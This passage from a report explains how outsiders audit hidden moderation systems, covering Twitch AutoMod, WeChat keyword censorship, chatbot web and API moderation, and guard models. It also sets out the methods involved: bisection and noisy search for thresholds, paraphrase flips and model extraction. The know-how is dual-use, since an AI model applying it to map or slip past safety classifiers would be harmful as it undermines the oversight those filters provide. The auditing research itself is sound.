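This is strong evidence that a slur is enough to trigger a block in posts like these. AutoMod also held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely", which contains no slur, so a slur is not always necessary. The slurs made the posts more hateful, so a filter that detected hate perfectly would also have blocked all 110. The harmless sentences are better evidence that AutoMod responds to words largely regardless of their meaning, because a filter that accurately assessed meaning would have let them through.

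Hartmann and colleagues used a cleaner test, swapping words that should not affect the score. For example, a service should score "My neighbour is gay" the same as "My neighbour is straight", so any gap must come from the changed word. They drew up 34 word pairs and applied them to 25,738 pairs of sentences built from templates and 9,190 based on real posts.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service. The average rise was 0.24 for "gay", compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A rise of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.50. The effects were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because a score already close to 1 has little room to rise. But terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than "White".

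A word-swap test can only measure the influence of the words the testers swap. Google's service often flagged harmless texts about Muslims, but putting the word "Muslim" into a sentence had less effect than the researchers expected. They suspected that related words such as "Islam" caused the false flags.

To look for influential words without choosing them in advance, they used SHAP, a method that credits each part of an input for its share of the score. SHAP blanks out different combinations of words, gets a score for each version, and works out how much each word adds on average. If f(S) is the score when only the words in S are visible, the credit for word i in a text of n words is

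φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, including the empty set.

With two words, SHAP credits each word with the average of two differences in score. Suppose a text scores 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.40 with only the first visible, 0.20 with only the second, and 0.70 with both. The first word adds 0.30 on its own and 0.50 when the second is already visible, so its credit is 0.40. The second adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its credit is 0.20. The credits add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70. But they don't show the interaction between the words, which together add 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone. SHAP splits that extra 0.20 evenly between them.

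A 20-word text has over a million possible subsets of words, so in practice SHAP software estimates each word's contribution to the score from a sample of them. The analysis still needed more than a million queries, and it took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft's service. To save effort, the researchers ran it only on texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misclassified.

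Words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "jews", caused many of the false alarms. They made up 26 of the 50 most influential words in Google's false alarms. In the misses, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by likely cause, using the SHAP credits as a guide. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the sorting was partly subjective. The analysis covered only errors, so the same words may matter less in the decisions the services got right.

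### Missing messages and banned accounts

The researchers auditing Twitch expected every message to either appear in the chat or go to AutoMod's queue, but some did neither. The researchers sent a few of these again by hand and found that Twitch was blocking them before they reached AutoMod. Most contained particular slurs, so the researchers inferred that Twitch had an earlier, undocumented filter, probably a site-wide blocklist.

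They found this filter only because they had recorded every message they sent and could check both places where it might end up. Someone watching only the chat would have attributed these blocks to AutoMod. In a test with AutoMod's race and religion filter turned off, the earlier filter accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, compared with 6.1% for hate against Jews and 8.6% for hate against Muslims. It may also have made some of the 110 blocks in the slur test. The paper does not say which filter caught each post.

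AutoMod did not seem to take earlier messages into account. When Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful SBIC posts on their own, it blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless posts, it blocked the same 35, and changing the order made no difference. Because the posts had nothing to do with each other, this is good evidence that unrelated messages don't affect the decision, but much weaker evidence about a real argument, in which one message replies to another.

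However, Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, even though they stayed within its message rate limit. The researchers suspected that anti-fraud measures caused the bans but could not confirm this. AutoMod may therefore have evaluated each message on its own while another part of Twitch kept track of the accounts.

The team also tested evasion. It told Twitch about its findings before publishing them.

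### The blocked lists on WeChat

A list of blocked phrases is easier to recover than a classifier, because anyone can check an entry by sending it. If an app stores its list on the user's device, researchers can sometimes extract all of it. WeChat filters messages on its servers, so researchers have to send samples and see what arrives.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has audited moderation systems for years. Its *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reported that WeChat blocked more keywords in group chats than in one-to-one chats, possibly because a group message reaches more people. WeChat had also stopped warning users when it blocked a message, so a tester has to watch the receiving account as well.

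Many triggers are combinations, which block a message only if it contains every part. This is a simple interaction, since each part may be harmless alone. By 2017, Citizen Lab had found 41 blocked combinations about China's mass arrest of human rights lawyers (Fortune, 2017). In 2020, it found more than 500 about COVID-19 (Citizen Lab, *WeChat Censorship*).

Lists like these are the audits' most concrete result, but they include only what researchers thought to test, and they can be wrong. Ruohan Xiong and Jeffrey Knockel found in 2019 that an earlier method of identifying which words got a news article blocked gave the wrong answer in 44% of test cases, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software. Their published code, *censored keyword isolation*, has versions for cases where word order matters and cases where it doesn't. Their data contained 1,956 confirmed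 combinations from 5,521 articles. Lantern notes that the main limit on collecting more was the cost of registering accounts, because platforms ban test accounts that send too much sensitive content.

Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) studied image filtering on WeChat Moments, a feed that users share with their friends, and found two algorithms. One reads any text in an image and compares it with a list of sensitive keywords. The other compares the image visually with a list of banned images. If either finds a match, WeChat hides the image from every account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number, except the account that posted it. The visual comparison tolerates some changes to an image, so it must use some similarity threshold.

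These checks often took several seconds, which is too slow for a live chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat avoided the delay by keeping an index of file fingerprints that it could check immediately. The discovery led Citizen Lab to correct two earlier findings, which had been artefacts of how WeChat filtered chat images in real time and how the researchers had run their tests. The index makes the filter stateful, so a tester who does not know about it can easily mistake its current contents for a fixed rule.

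WeChat also monitors what international accounts send to help decide what to block for accounts registered in China. A tester who watched every message on their own accounts might still not see why WeChat had added an item to its blocklist.

### One provider, two channels

A chatbot company might moderate its web page and its API (the channel that other software uses) differently, just as WeChat can treat group chats and private chats differently. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in October 2025 for *Dual Standards* (2026). They sent each chatbot 100 sensitive questions and statements through both channels, collecting 400 replies. Two of the researchers then judged together which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs.

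| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

The researchers concluded that both companies moderate their web pages more strictly, because all three judges leaned that way. But the human judges found very little difference, and ten coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to four about three-quarters of the time. The large gaps come from the judgments made by Claude, which agreed with the human judges on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

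A fourth judge, a classifier that labelled each reply separately, marked 86% of ChatGPT's web replies as moderated but only 26% of its API replies. For Gemini, the API rate was higher, at 89% compared with 78% for the web.

The study also can't show what caused any difference. The judges saw replies, not flags, and a cautious reply can come from the chatbot's training, from hidden instructions on the web page or from a separate filter. Chatbots' answers also vary between attempts, and the researchers collected only one reply per statement from each channel. ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies, while Gemini's web replies were clearly shorter than its API replies. Lipphardt and colleagues said they could not tell policy choices from technical causes. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a rule inferred through one channel holds in the other, but they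 do not establish that the web thresholds are stricter.

### Learning from past decisions

Other researchers have inferred moderation criteria without sending any test content. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used comments that Reddit's moderators had removed between May 2016 and March 2017, and an equal number that had stayed up. For each of 97 communities, they trained a model to predict removals. Each model learns to judge a comment from two separate pieces of it, so it can also score a phrase of a few words by itself. The researchers put these phrases and scores in a table to compare communities.

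In the politics community, for example, "do you speak english" scored 0.94, compared with an average of 0.59 elsewhere, because users wrote it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. These scores come from the researchers' model and are not thresholds that moderators applied. They predict removals fairly well. The model reached an AUC of 0.83 using only three-word sequences from each comment, while a standard model that used the whole comment reached 0.90.

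ChatGPT predicted removals slightly worse when the researchers gave it a community's official rules than when they gave it only the community's name.

Records of past moderation decisions often lack the context that explains them. In a fantasy football community, phrases like "should I use" predicted removal. The community bans separate threads about a user's own team, so the trigger was probably where people asked such questions. The data did not show which thread a comment came from, so the model could use only the comment's wording.

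The word "mod", short for moderator, was another strong predictor of removal. In 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments that contained it, which Kim and colleagues took as support for the idea that many communities tolerate little discussion of moderators. But half the comments in their dataset had been removed, compared with about 5% on Reddit itself. If the 90% figure comes from that balanced dataset, the odds of removal in normal use would be 9 × 5/95, a rate of about 32%, which is still high but means that most comments containing the word would stay up.

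*Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) studied how YouTube decides which videos may earn money from advertising. At the time, YouTube showed ads only on videos that were earning money for their creators, so anyone could infer a video's status by checking for ads. From July to September 2020, the researchers checked each new video from thousands of channels at least once every two hours. They included many controversial channels to have more decisions to observe.

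Only 0.48% of the videos lost their ads during the study, including those that later got them back. Creators can upload a video unlisted, get a first decision within an hour, and edit the video before anyone sees it. The study could not observe these early decisions, which may well be the majority, so 0.48% is not the rate at which YouTube refuses ads.

Smaller channels lost ads more often and more quickly than larger ones, and were less likely to get them back. Videos on some topics also lost ads more often than others. The researchers checked some cases by hand and found that copyright claims explained some of them, but they could not explain others. They could not upload the same video to a small channel and a large one, so they can't say whether size itself influenced the algorithm. YouTube says that human reviewers prioritize videos with a lot of traffic, which could partly explain why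 larger channels were more likely to get their ads back.

Nobody can now repeat the study in the same way, because in November 2020 YouTube began showing ads on videos that earn their creators nothing. The presence of an ad therefore no longer reveals the decision.

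## How a single threshold can be located

None of the audits recovered a threshold on a hidden score, but the problem is simple in theory if a system applies one fixed threshold to one score. How precisely an outsider can locate that threshold depends mainly on whether they can see the score, put the inputs in order and count on the same answer each time.

### When the score is visible

Suppose a caller sends five comments to a hosted moderation system and gets back a score and a flag for each. With invented numbers:

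| Comment | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | no |
| B | 0.40 | no |
| C | 0.50 | no |
| D | 0.60 | yes |
| E | 0.90 | yes |

If the system flags every score that reaches the threshold, comment C shows that the threshold is above 0.50, and comment D shows that it is no higher than 0.60. The other three comments don't narrow this range. To narrow it further, the caller needs a comment that scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

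More comments narrow the gap around the threshold. If n scores are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the gap is about 2/(n + 1) wide on average, so 99 comments would leave a gap of about 0.02. If most comments score close to 0 or 1, a gap in the middle will be wider than this.

Suppose a sixth comment scores 0.65 and gets no flag. No single threshold fits all six results, but the caller can look for the one that makes the fewest mistakes. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) describes how to do this when some of the data are wrong. Moving the threshold changes a prediction only when it crosses an observed score, so the caller only needs to sort the scores and try one threshold in each gap. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.80 each make one mistake, the first on the new comment and the second on comment D. The caller can't tell which is right,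 or whether the system uses something besides the score.

*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, tested a commercial service that returns both a risk score and a recommended action. On English messages about gambling harm, the score separated harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly, so some threshold would have classified every message correctly. But the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. Either a threshold set too high or a decision rule that uses more than the score would explain this. If the service recommended action on one message but not on another with a higher score, that would be evidence against a single fixed threshold.

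### Halving the range

A caller who sees only flags can still locate a threshold if the inputs have a natural order. Suppose a system flags every comment that reaches a certain length, and the caller knows only that this length is between 1 and 1,024 characters. Trying each length in turn could take more than a thousand queries. Bisection takes ten. The caller tests the middle of the range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. If the hidden threshold is 300 characters, the search goes like this:

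| Length tested | Flag | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | yes | 1–512 |
| 256 | no | 257–512 |
| 384 | yes | 257–384 |
| 320 | yes | 257–320 |
| 288 | no | 289–320 |
| 304 | yes | 289–304 |
| 296 | no | 297–304 |
| 300 | yes | 297–300 |
| 298 | no | 299–300 |
| 299 | no | 300 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original size. In general, finding one of n possible thresholds takes log₂ n answers, so twenty are enough for about a million thresholds. No method can guarantee finding the threshold with fewer answers, because ten yes-or-no answers, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations.

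The same method works for distance or time. The testers of login engines used a few fixed locations instead, so they could place a threshold only somewhere between Frankfurt and Paris.

Bisection assumes that the answer changes only once along the scale. If the system flagged only comments of 300 to 600 characters, the ten answers in the table would not change. The caller would find the threshold at 300 but have no evidence of the one at 600.

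### When the same input gets different answers

Plain bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the system fails to flag the 512-character comment by chance. The caller then searches between 513 and 1,024, gets nine correct answers, and concludes that the threshold is 513. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. At a 10% error rate, asking each question nine times makes the whole search about 99% reliable and takes 90 queries in total.

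A more efficient method starts by treating all 1,024 lengths as equally likely thresholds and never rules any of them out completely. A flag at 512 raises the probability that the threshold is in the lower half from 50% to 90%. The caller then tests the length that divides the total probability in half and updates the probabilities again. If an early answer was wrong, later answers gradually outweigh it.

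Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give a formula for the cost of this approach, which Burnashev and Zigangirov had worked out earlier. If each answer is wrong with probability p, and the caller accepts a probability δ of ending up with the wrong threshold, the average number of queries is at most

[log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)] / [1 − H(p)]

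where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The denominator is the amount of information in one answer. It is 1 when answers are always right and 0 when they are no better than coin tosses. For 1,024 possible thresholds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Chance that plain bisection succeeds | Average queries with the better method |
|---|---|---|
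| 1% | 90% | 25 |
| 10% | 35% | 37 |
| 30% | 3% | 150 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 590 |

The number of queries needed rises steeply as the error rate p approaches 50%. This is also true when each query is simply repeated. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a bound in which the number of repeats grows with 1/(½ − p)², so it quadruples when the error rate rises from 30% to 40%.

Real moderation systems do vary from run to run, though it is hard to say by how much. Tuzhykov sent 2,332 messages through the same version of the service three times, and 74 (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of several moderation systems, found that the share of harmful prompts detected by OpenAI's moderation model varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over five runs. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the overall share can stay almost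 constant while individual decisions change in both directions.

Both figures probably understate the difficulty of finding a threshold. Most messages in a test set are not close to the threshold, but bisection soon reaches inputs that are, and a small random change in the score can flip whether they are flagged. Gretta and Price compare this to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population. A very small or large dose gives a clear answer, but a dose close to that one doesn't.

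With this variation, there may be no exact length at which flags begin. The caller could instead look for the length that the system flags half the time. But measuring a flag rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers, and to within one point about 9,600 (both with 95% confidence). Gretta and Price therefore require only a point where the rate is close to the target, so the result is a narrow range rather than a single number.

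All these calculations assume that errors are independent. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) points out that repeated checks give less assurance when one error makes the next more predictable. For example, if a service stores its first answer to a comment and returns it whenever the same comment arrives again, nine identical answers provide no more evidence than one.

### Why flags do not reveal the internal number

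Even perfect answers can't reveal the threshold's value on the system's own scale. Squaring the scores and the threshold is just one of many changes that leave every flag the same, because any function that always increases has this effect. If g is such a function, s is a score and t is the threshold, then

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t)

For instance, a system could convert each score into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), a scale that statisticians often use for probabilities. If the threshold in the five-comment example is 0.55, it becomes 0.20 on the new scale:

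| Comment | Original score | Log-odds | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −1.39 | no |
| B | 0.40 | −0.41 | no |
| C | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |
| D | 0.60 | 0.41 | yes |
| E | 0.90 | 2.20 | yes |

The two systems agree on these five comments and on every other possible comment.

The caller can learn the decision boundary in units of the input. In the bisection example, it is 300 characters. The system might turn 300 characters into a score of 0.55 or 7, but the caller can predict every decision without knowing the score.

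Neural networks have a similar ambiguity. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, note that someone can rescale a network's internal weights, or reorder the neurons in a layer, without changing any of its answers. Someone who sees only the answers can therefore, at most, identify a group of networks that behave identically.

### Why text is harder

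A moderation system's decision usually depends more on a comment's meaning than on its length, and meaning has no natural single scale. No sentence is exactly halfway between "You're late again" and "Late again and I'll strangle you". A tester could write several versions in between, but another tester might put them in a different order. The results might also change from unflagged to flagged and back again as the tester moves through the versions.

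Two sentences with almost the same meaning can get very different scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six openly available guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the first counts as safe and the second as unsafe. The second implies that the request was unsafe, but both are harmless refusals.

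The researchers also had a language model paraphrase many replies, and checked whether any paraphrase got the opposite result from the original. This happened for 24% to 83% of replies that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the guard model, and for less than 1% of replies that scored at least 0.75. Wording therefore matters most in the middle of the scale, where someone looking for this threshold would need to test. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some of the changed results may reflect real differences in meaning.

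Editing a sentence changes several of its properties at once. *RATE* (2024), a study of models that score chatbot replies, used a language model to change one property of a text, such as whether its tone was positive, and then to change it back. If the rewriting had affected only that property, the second change should have restored the original scores. It didn't, which suggests the rewriting also altered other things that affected the scores.

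In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a tester can misread a changed output. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result is not by itself evidence that the model treats men and women differently.

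Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every deliberate change with a harmless rewording of about the same size. Their method can still detect real effects, such as the clear gender bias they found when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. If a moderation system flags a text after one word is changed, that is weak evidence about the word unless harmless rewordings usually leave the result unchanged.

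Some parts of a moderation system have a natural scale, such as a limit on violations per month. Bisection suits these better in principle, although each test may itself add to the violation count.

### Copying a whole model

Another approach is to build a copy of the model that gives the same answers, instead of locating the threshold. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that this could take surprisingly few queries. They tested it on models they trained themselves or that were publicly available, including some hosted by Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning company.

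At the time, these services returned a confidence value with each prediction, similar to a moderation score. The researchers used those values to make copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Copying took 650 and 1,485 queries for two Amazon models, and 1,150 and 4,013 for two BigML models.

When the researchers could see only the predicted category, without confidence values, copying took more queries but often still worked. For simple models with two categories, an average of 827 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. Copying models with more categories took an average of 26,000 queries to exceed 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as with confidence values. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on realistic inputs and 98.2% on random ones.

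A copy can agree closely with the original model without having the decision boundary in exactly the right place. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the realistic inputs seemed to be far from the boundary on average, where even a rough copy would classify them correctly. The models they copied were also much simpler than a modern text classifier. Many used a short list of features, such as the answers to a survey, so the researchers could vary each one separately.

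Later researchers tried to recover a neural network's internal weights from its predicted categories alone. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a method that they expected to require only moderately more work as the network grew. Ito and colleagues found that this isn't always true, because some neurons in deep networks almost never switch off, and observing them do so can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. They proposed a method that avoids this problem and reproduces the network's behaviour, though it doesn't always recover the exact weights.

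Extracting even tiny networks still takes many queries. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used about 21 million queries to recover the first layer of a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and about 4.9 billion to recover 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer.

### One yes-or-no question per example

Yes-or-no answers can also show whether hidden scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the real rate of violations, without revealing any of the scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies how an evaluator can check this using a set of examples with known correct answers. For each example, the evaluator chooses a threshold and asks once whether the hidden score reaches it.

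Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 2,000 labelled comments into two equal groups and asks about a threshold of 0.6 in one group and 0.8 in the other.

| | Reach 0.6 (first group) | Reach 0.8 (second group) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| Violations | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Because the groups are random, their scores should be distributed similarly. About 250 in every 1,000 comments must therefore score between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 80 of those are violations. That is a rate of 32%, whereas calibrated scores would give a rate between 60% and 80%. The evaluator can tell that the scores in this range are much too high without knowing the exact score of any comment.

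Having only one answer per comment makes the estimate less precise. Plaud and colleagues found that the expected squared error in measuring calibration falls roughly as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of examples, compared with N^(−2/3) when the scores are visible. At these rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many examples, or about 32 times as many if the scores are visible. These rates are upper limits on the error of the methods studied, and a better method might need fewer examples.

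The researchers also used the answers to correct badly calibrated scores. They tested this on four openly available language models answering true-or-false questions, so they could compare the results with the real scores. With one query per example, the correction achieved more than 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the scores. An earlier method, which reconstructs each score through repeated queries, needed five or six queries per example to do about as well.

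Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy of the model that could predict its answer to any new input. Plaud and colleagues wanted to know how far to trust the scores across a whole set of examples, and they ruled out asking about the same example twice. No one could use their results to predict whether a particular comment will be flagged.

The method also requires an evaluator who can choose the threshold on a known scale, which many services do not allow. If a moderation system has one fixed, hidden threshold, the evaluator can only count how many violations and how many harmless comments reach it, which gives the same error rates that the audits measured. Twitch's AutoMod partly meets this requirement because it offers strictness levels, but they are not on a known scale.

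## When several signals or past behaviour affect the decision

Bisection can find a threshold for comment length if nothing else that affects the decision changes during the tests. But a moderation system may combine several signals, and it may also use the user's past behaviour. The length threshold can then move when another signal changes, and the tests themselves can move it because they become part of that past behaviour.

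### Four ways to combine signals

Suppose a system gives each comment two scores between 0 and 1, a for threats and b for harassment. It could combine them in several ways:

| Method | When the system flags a comment |
|---|---|
| Any one suffices | a ≥ t₁ or b ≥ t₂ |
| All are required | a ≥ t₁ and b ≥ t₂ |
| Weighted sum | w₁a + w₂b ≥ t |
| Learned function | f(a, b) ≥ t, where training on examples has determined f |

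OpenAI's moderation endpoint uses the first method for its overall flag, and WeChat's blocked combinations use the second.

In a weighted sum, a high value of one signal can make up for a low value of another. Suppose the system flags comments when 2a + b reaches 1, where a is the threat score and b is the harassment score. A comment whose harassment score falls by 0.2 gets the same result if its threat score rises by 0.1. Doubling both weights and the threshold changes no decision, so even someone who could set both scores freely could recover only the ratios between the weights and the threshold.

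A learned function can behave like each of the other three on different inputs. A decision tree, for example, might require both scores to be high for an established account but only one for a new account.

### Two rules that look the same

Rule A flags a comment when a or b reaches 0.8. Rule B flags it when a + b reaches 0.8. A tester who varies one score and leaves the other at zero gets identical results from both:

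| a | b | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | no | no |
| 0.8 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0.7 | no | no |
| 0 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |

Only the last row separates them.

Under rule B, the threshold for a is 0.8 − b, so it falls from 0.8 when b is zero to 0.3 when b is 0.5. Under rule A, it stays at 0.8 for every value of b below 0.8. If the system required both scores to reach 0.8, a tester who left b at zero would never see a flag, just as changing only the browser never made LinkedIn ask for extra proof. A reported threshold for a is therefore incomplete without the value of b.

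With real comments, a tester usually can't hold b at zero, because a threat tends to raise the harassment score too. Suppose b is always half of a in the comments tested. Under rule B, flags would then begin at a = 0.53, and a tester who didn't know about b would report that as the threshold. That threshold would correctly predict decisions on similar comments, but not on threats phrased politely enough to keep b low.

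### Why several rules can fit every observation

Repeating the search for a's threshold at several values of b shows where the decision boundary lies. As b rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, rule B's threshold for a falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while rule A's stays the same. This is much better evidence than two searches with the other signal at zero, but each value of b needs a new search, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of signals.

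Testing combinations rules out some explanations and leaves others. If the comment with a = b = 0.5 gets no flag, that rules out rule B but doesn't prove rule A. A rule that flags comments when a² + b² reaches 0.64 would also give every result in rule A's column. The two rules differ at a = b = 0.6, where only the rule with squares raises a flag. A tester could check that point too, but could then find another rule that fits the new result.

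Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, use the term "version space" for the set of possible models that agree with every answer so far. If only ten comments exist, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of flags. After seven answers, eight patterns remain, and they include every combination of flags on the three untested comments, so the answers have revealed nothing about those three.

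If the tester knows that the ten comments have a natural order and that the system applies one threshold to it, only 11 rules are possible, and four well-chosen queries are enough to find the right one. So few are needed mainly because of the assumption about what kind of rule it is, which the tester usually can't confirm from the answers.

Modern classifiers can be flexible enough to make this a practical concern. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained models on four datasets about credit, income and rearrest. They then searched for edits to a model's parameters that would reverse the decision on one person without changing the prediction for anyone else in the data. Such an edit existed for every person in the validation data except one, and it kept the model's average squared error within 1% of the original.

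This works because each person's prediction comes from a sum of adjustable numbers, such as the values at the ends of a decision tree's branches. Holding one person's prediction fixed puts one condition on those numbers. If the model has enough numbers and the conditions are independent, the numbers can still be adjusted to change the prediction for one more person. An auditor who queried the edited model about everyone else would not detect the change.

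The researchers made these edits deliberately, on models chosen because they had enough adjustable parameters. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that treats one person as an arbitrary exception. The researchers' result shows that matching answers can't prove that two rules are identical, but a tester may still have good reason to think a simple rule is more likely than a strange one.

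### Good predictions from the wrong rule

A simple rule can predict a system's decisions well without being the rule the system uses. Suppose the system uses rule B, but an outsider believes it uses rule A. Of 1,000 comments, 40 have at least one score of 0.8 or more, so both rules flag them. Another ten have two middling scores that add up to at least 0.8, and only rule B flags those. The outsider predicts 99% of the decisions correctly but misses ten of the 50 flags.

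The 99% figure depends on the mix of comments. If both scores were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the two rules would disagree on 32% of comments. New slang that raised both scores slightly could also make the rules disagree more often, and the outsider's predictions would then get worse even though the system had not changed.

Simple approximations work best when one signal decides most cases, or when the other signals rarely affect the decision. Such an approximation may be enough for a customer who wants to know how many ordinary reviews a filter will block, but it is less useful to someone whose comment has middling scores on two signals.

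Chou and colleagues call the models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is a model's error on new data and L* is the error of the best model, the set contains every model with L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*, where ε is a small margin. Models in the set can disagree about individual people, so an outsider's model can be accurate overall and still give the wrong answer, or the wrong reason, in a particular case.

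### Meta's rules for suspected scammers

Reuters obtained internal Meta documents describing a rule that uses several signals, counts past flags and treats customers differently. According to the stories reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions.

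The number of past flags mattered too. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts, according to other documents. It is unclear how these counts worked together with the 95% rule. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach to fraud.

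Someone who had watched only small advertisers might have inferred a limit of about eight flags, and would have been wrong about some large advertisers by a factor of more than 60. The number of flags interacts with how much the advertiser spends. The higher prices would have been even harder to detect from outside, because an advertiser who pays more in an auction can't easily tell whether the cause is a penalty or strong competition.

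The team that vetted suspicious advertisers also worked under a budget. According to a document, its actions in the first half of 2025 could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta said this was not a hard limit. If it did constrain the team, the decision on one advertiser could have depended on how much revenue Meta had already given up by acting against others, an amount no advertiser could observe.

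### Moore's result about machines with memory

A limit on past flags makes a system stateful, so a tester has to find out what the system stores (its "state") as well as how it responds.

Suppose a tester sends the same mild insult 100 times from one account and gets a warning each time. The system may always respond with a warning, or it may count the insults and ban the account at the 101st. Either rule would produce the same 100 warnings. If further insults also get warnings, a ban could still come at a higher count.

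*Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (Edward Moore, 1956) proves a general version of this. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine, with more internal states, that would have produced the same outputs but behaves differently later. So without a limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine with certainty.

If the number of states has a known limit, identification is possible in principle. When two machines with at most n states each start from a fixed state and can respond differently to the same inputs, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will show the difference. For a machine with at most ten states and two kinds of message, a tester could try every sequence of 19 messages, each on a new account, which would take 2¹⁹, or 524,288, accounts. Better methods need far fewer accounts for many machines, but not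 for one that, like a combination lock, reacts only to one particular sequence.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* restates Moore's result that no method is guaranteed to identify a machine with an unknown number of states, but adds that "a great part" of such machines can be identified. A tester can still guess the right machine, but can't be sure the guess is correct.

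In practice, a tester can assume that no hidden counter goes above, say, 20, and test up to that number. This is often reasonable, since a provider has little reason to allow 100 insults before acting. But intuition is an unreliable way to choose the limit, because few outsiders would have guessed the figure of 500 in Meta's documents.

### How one test affects the next

Reusing an account mixes the effect of an input with the effects of earlier tests. Suppose a system flags messages that score at least 0.60 from a new account, and lowers the threshold for that account by 0.10 after every flag. A tester sends one message that scores 0.55 and another that scores 0.65:

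| Order | Message scoring 0.55 | Message scoring 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 first | no flag | flag |
| 0.65 first | flag | flag |
| A new account for each | no flag | flag |

The lower-scoring message gets a flag only when it comes second. Bisection on a single account would do even worse. After a message at 0.50 got no flag and one at 0.75 did, the threshold would fall and every later message would be flagged. The search would end with a precise estimate just above 0.50, which would be wrong for a new account.

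Earlier tests can also make a system more lenient. At Amazon, solving one CAPTCHA seemed to prevent the next few.

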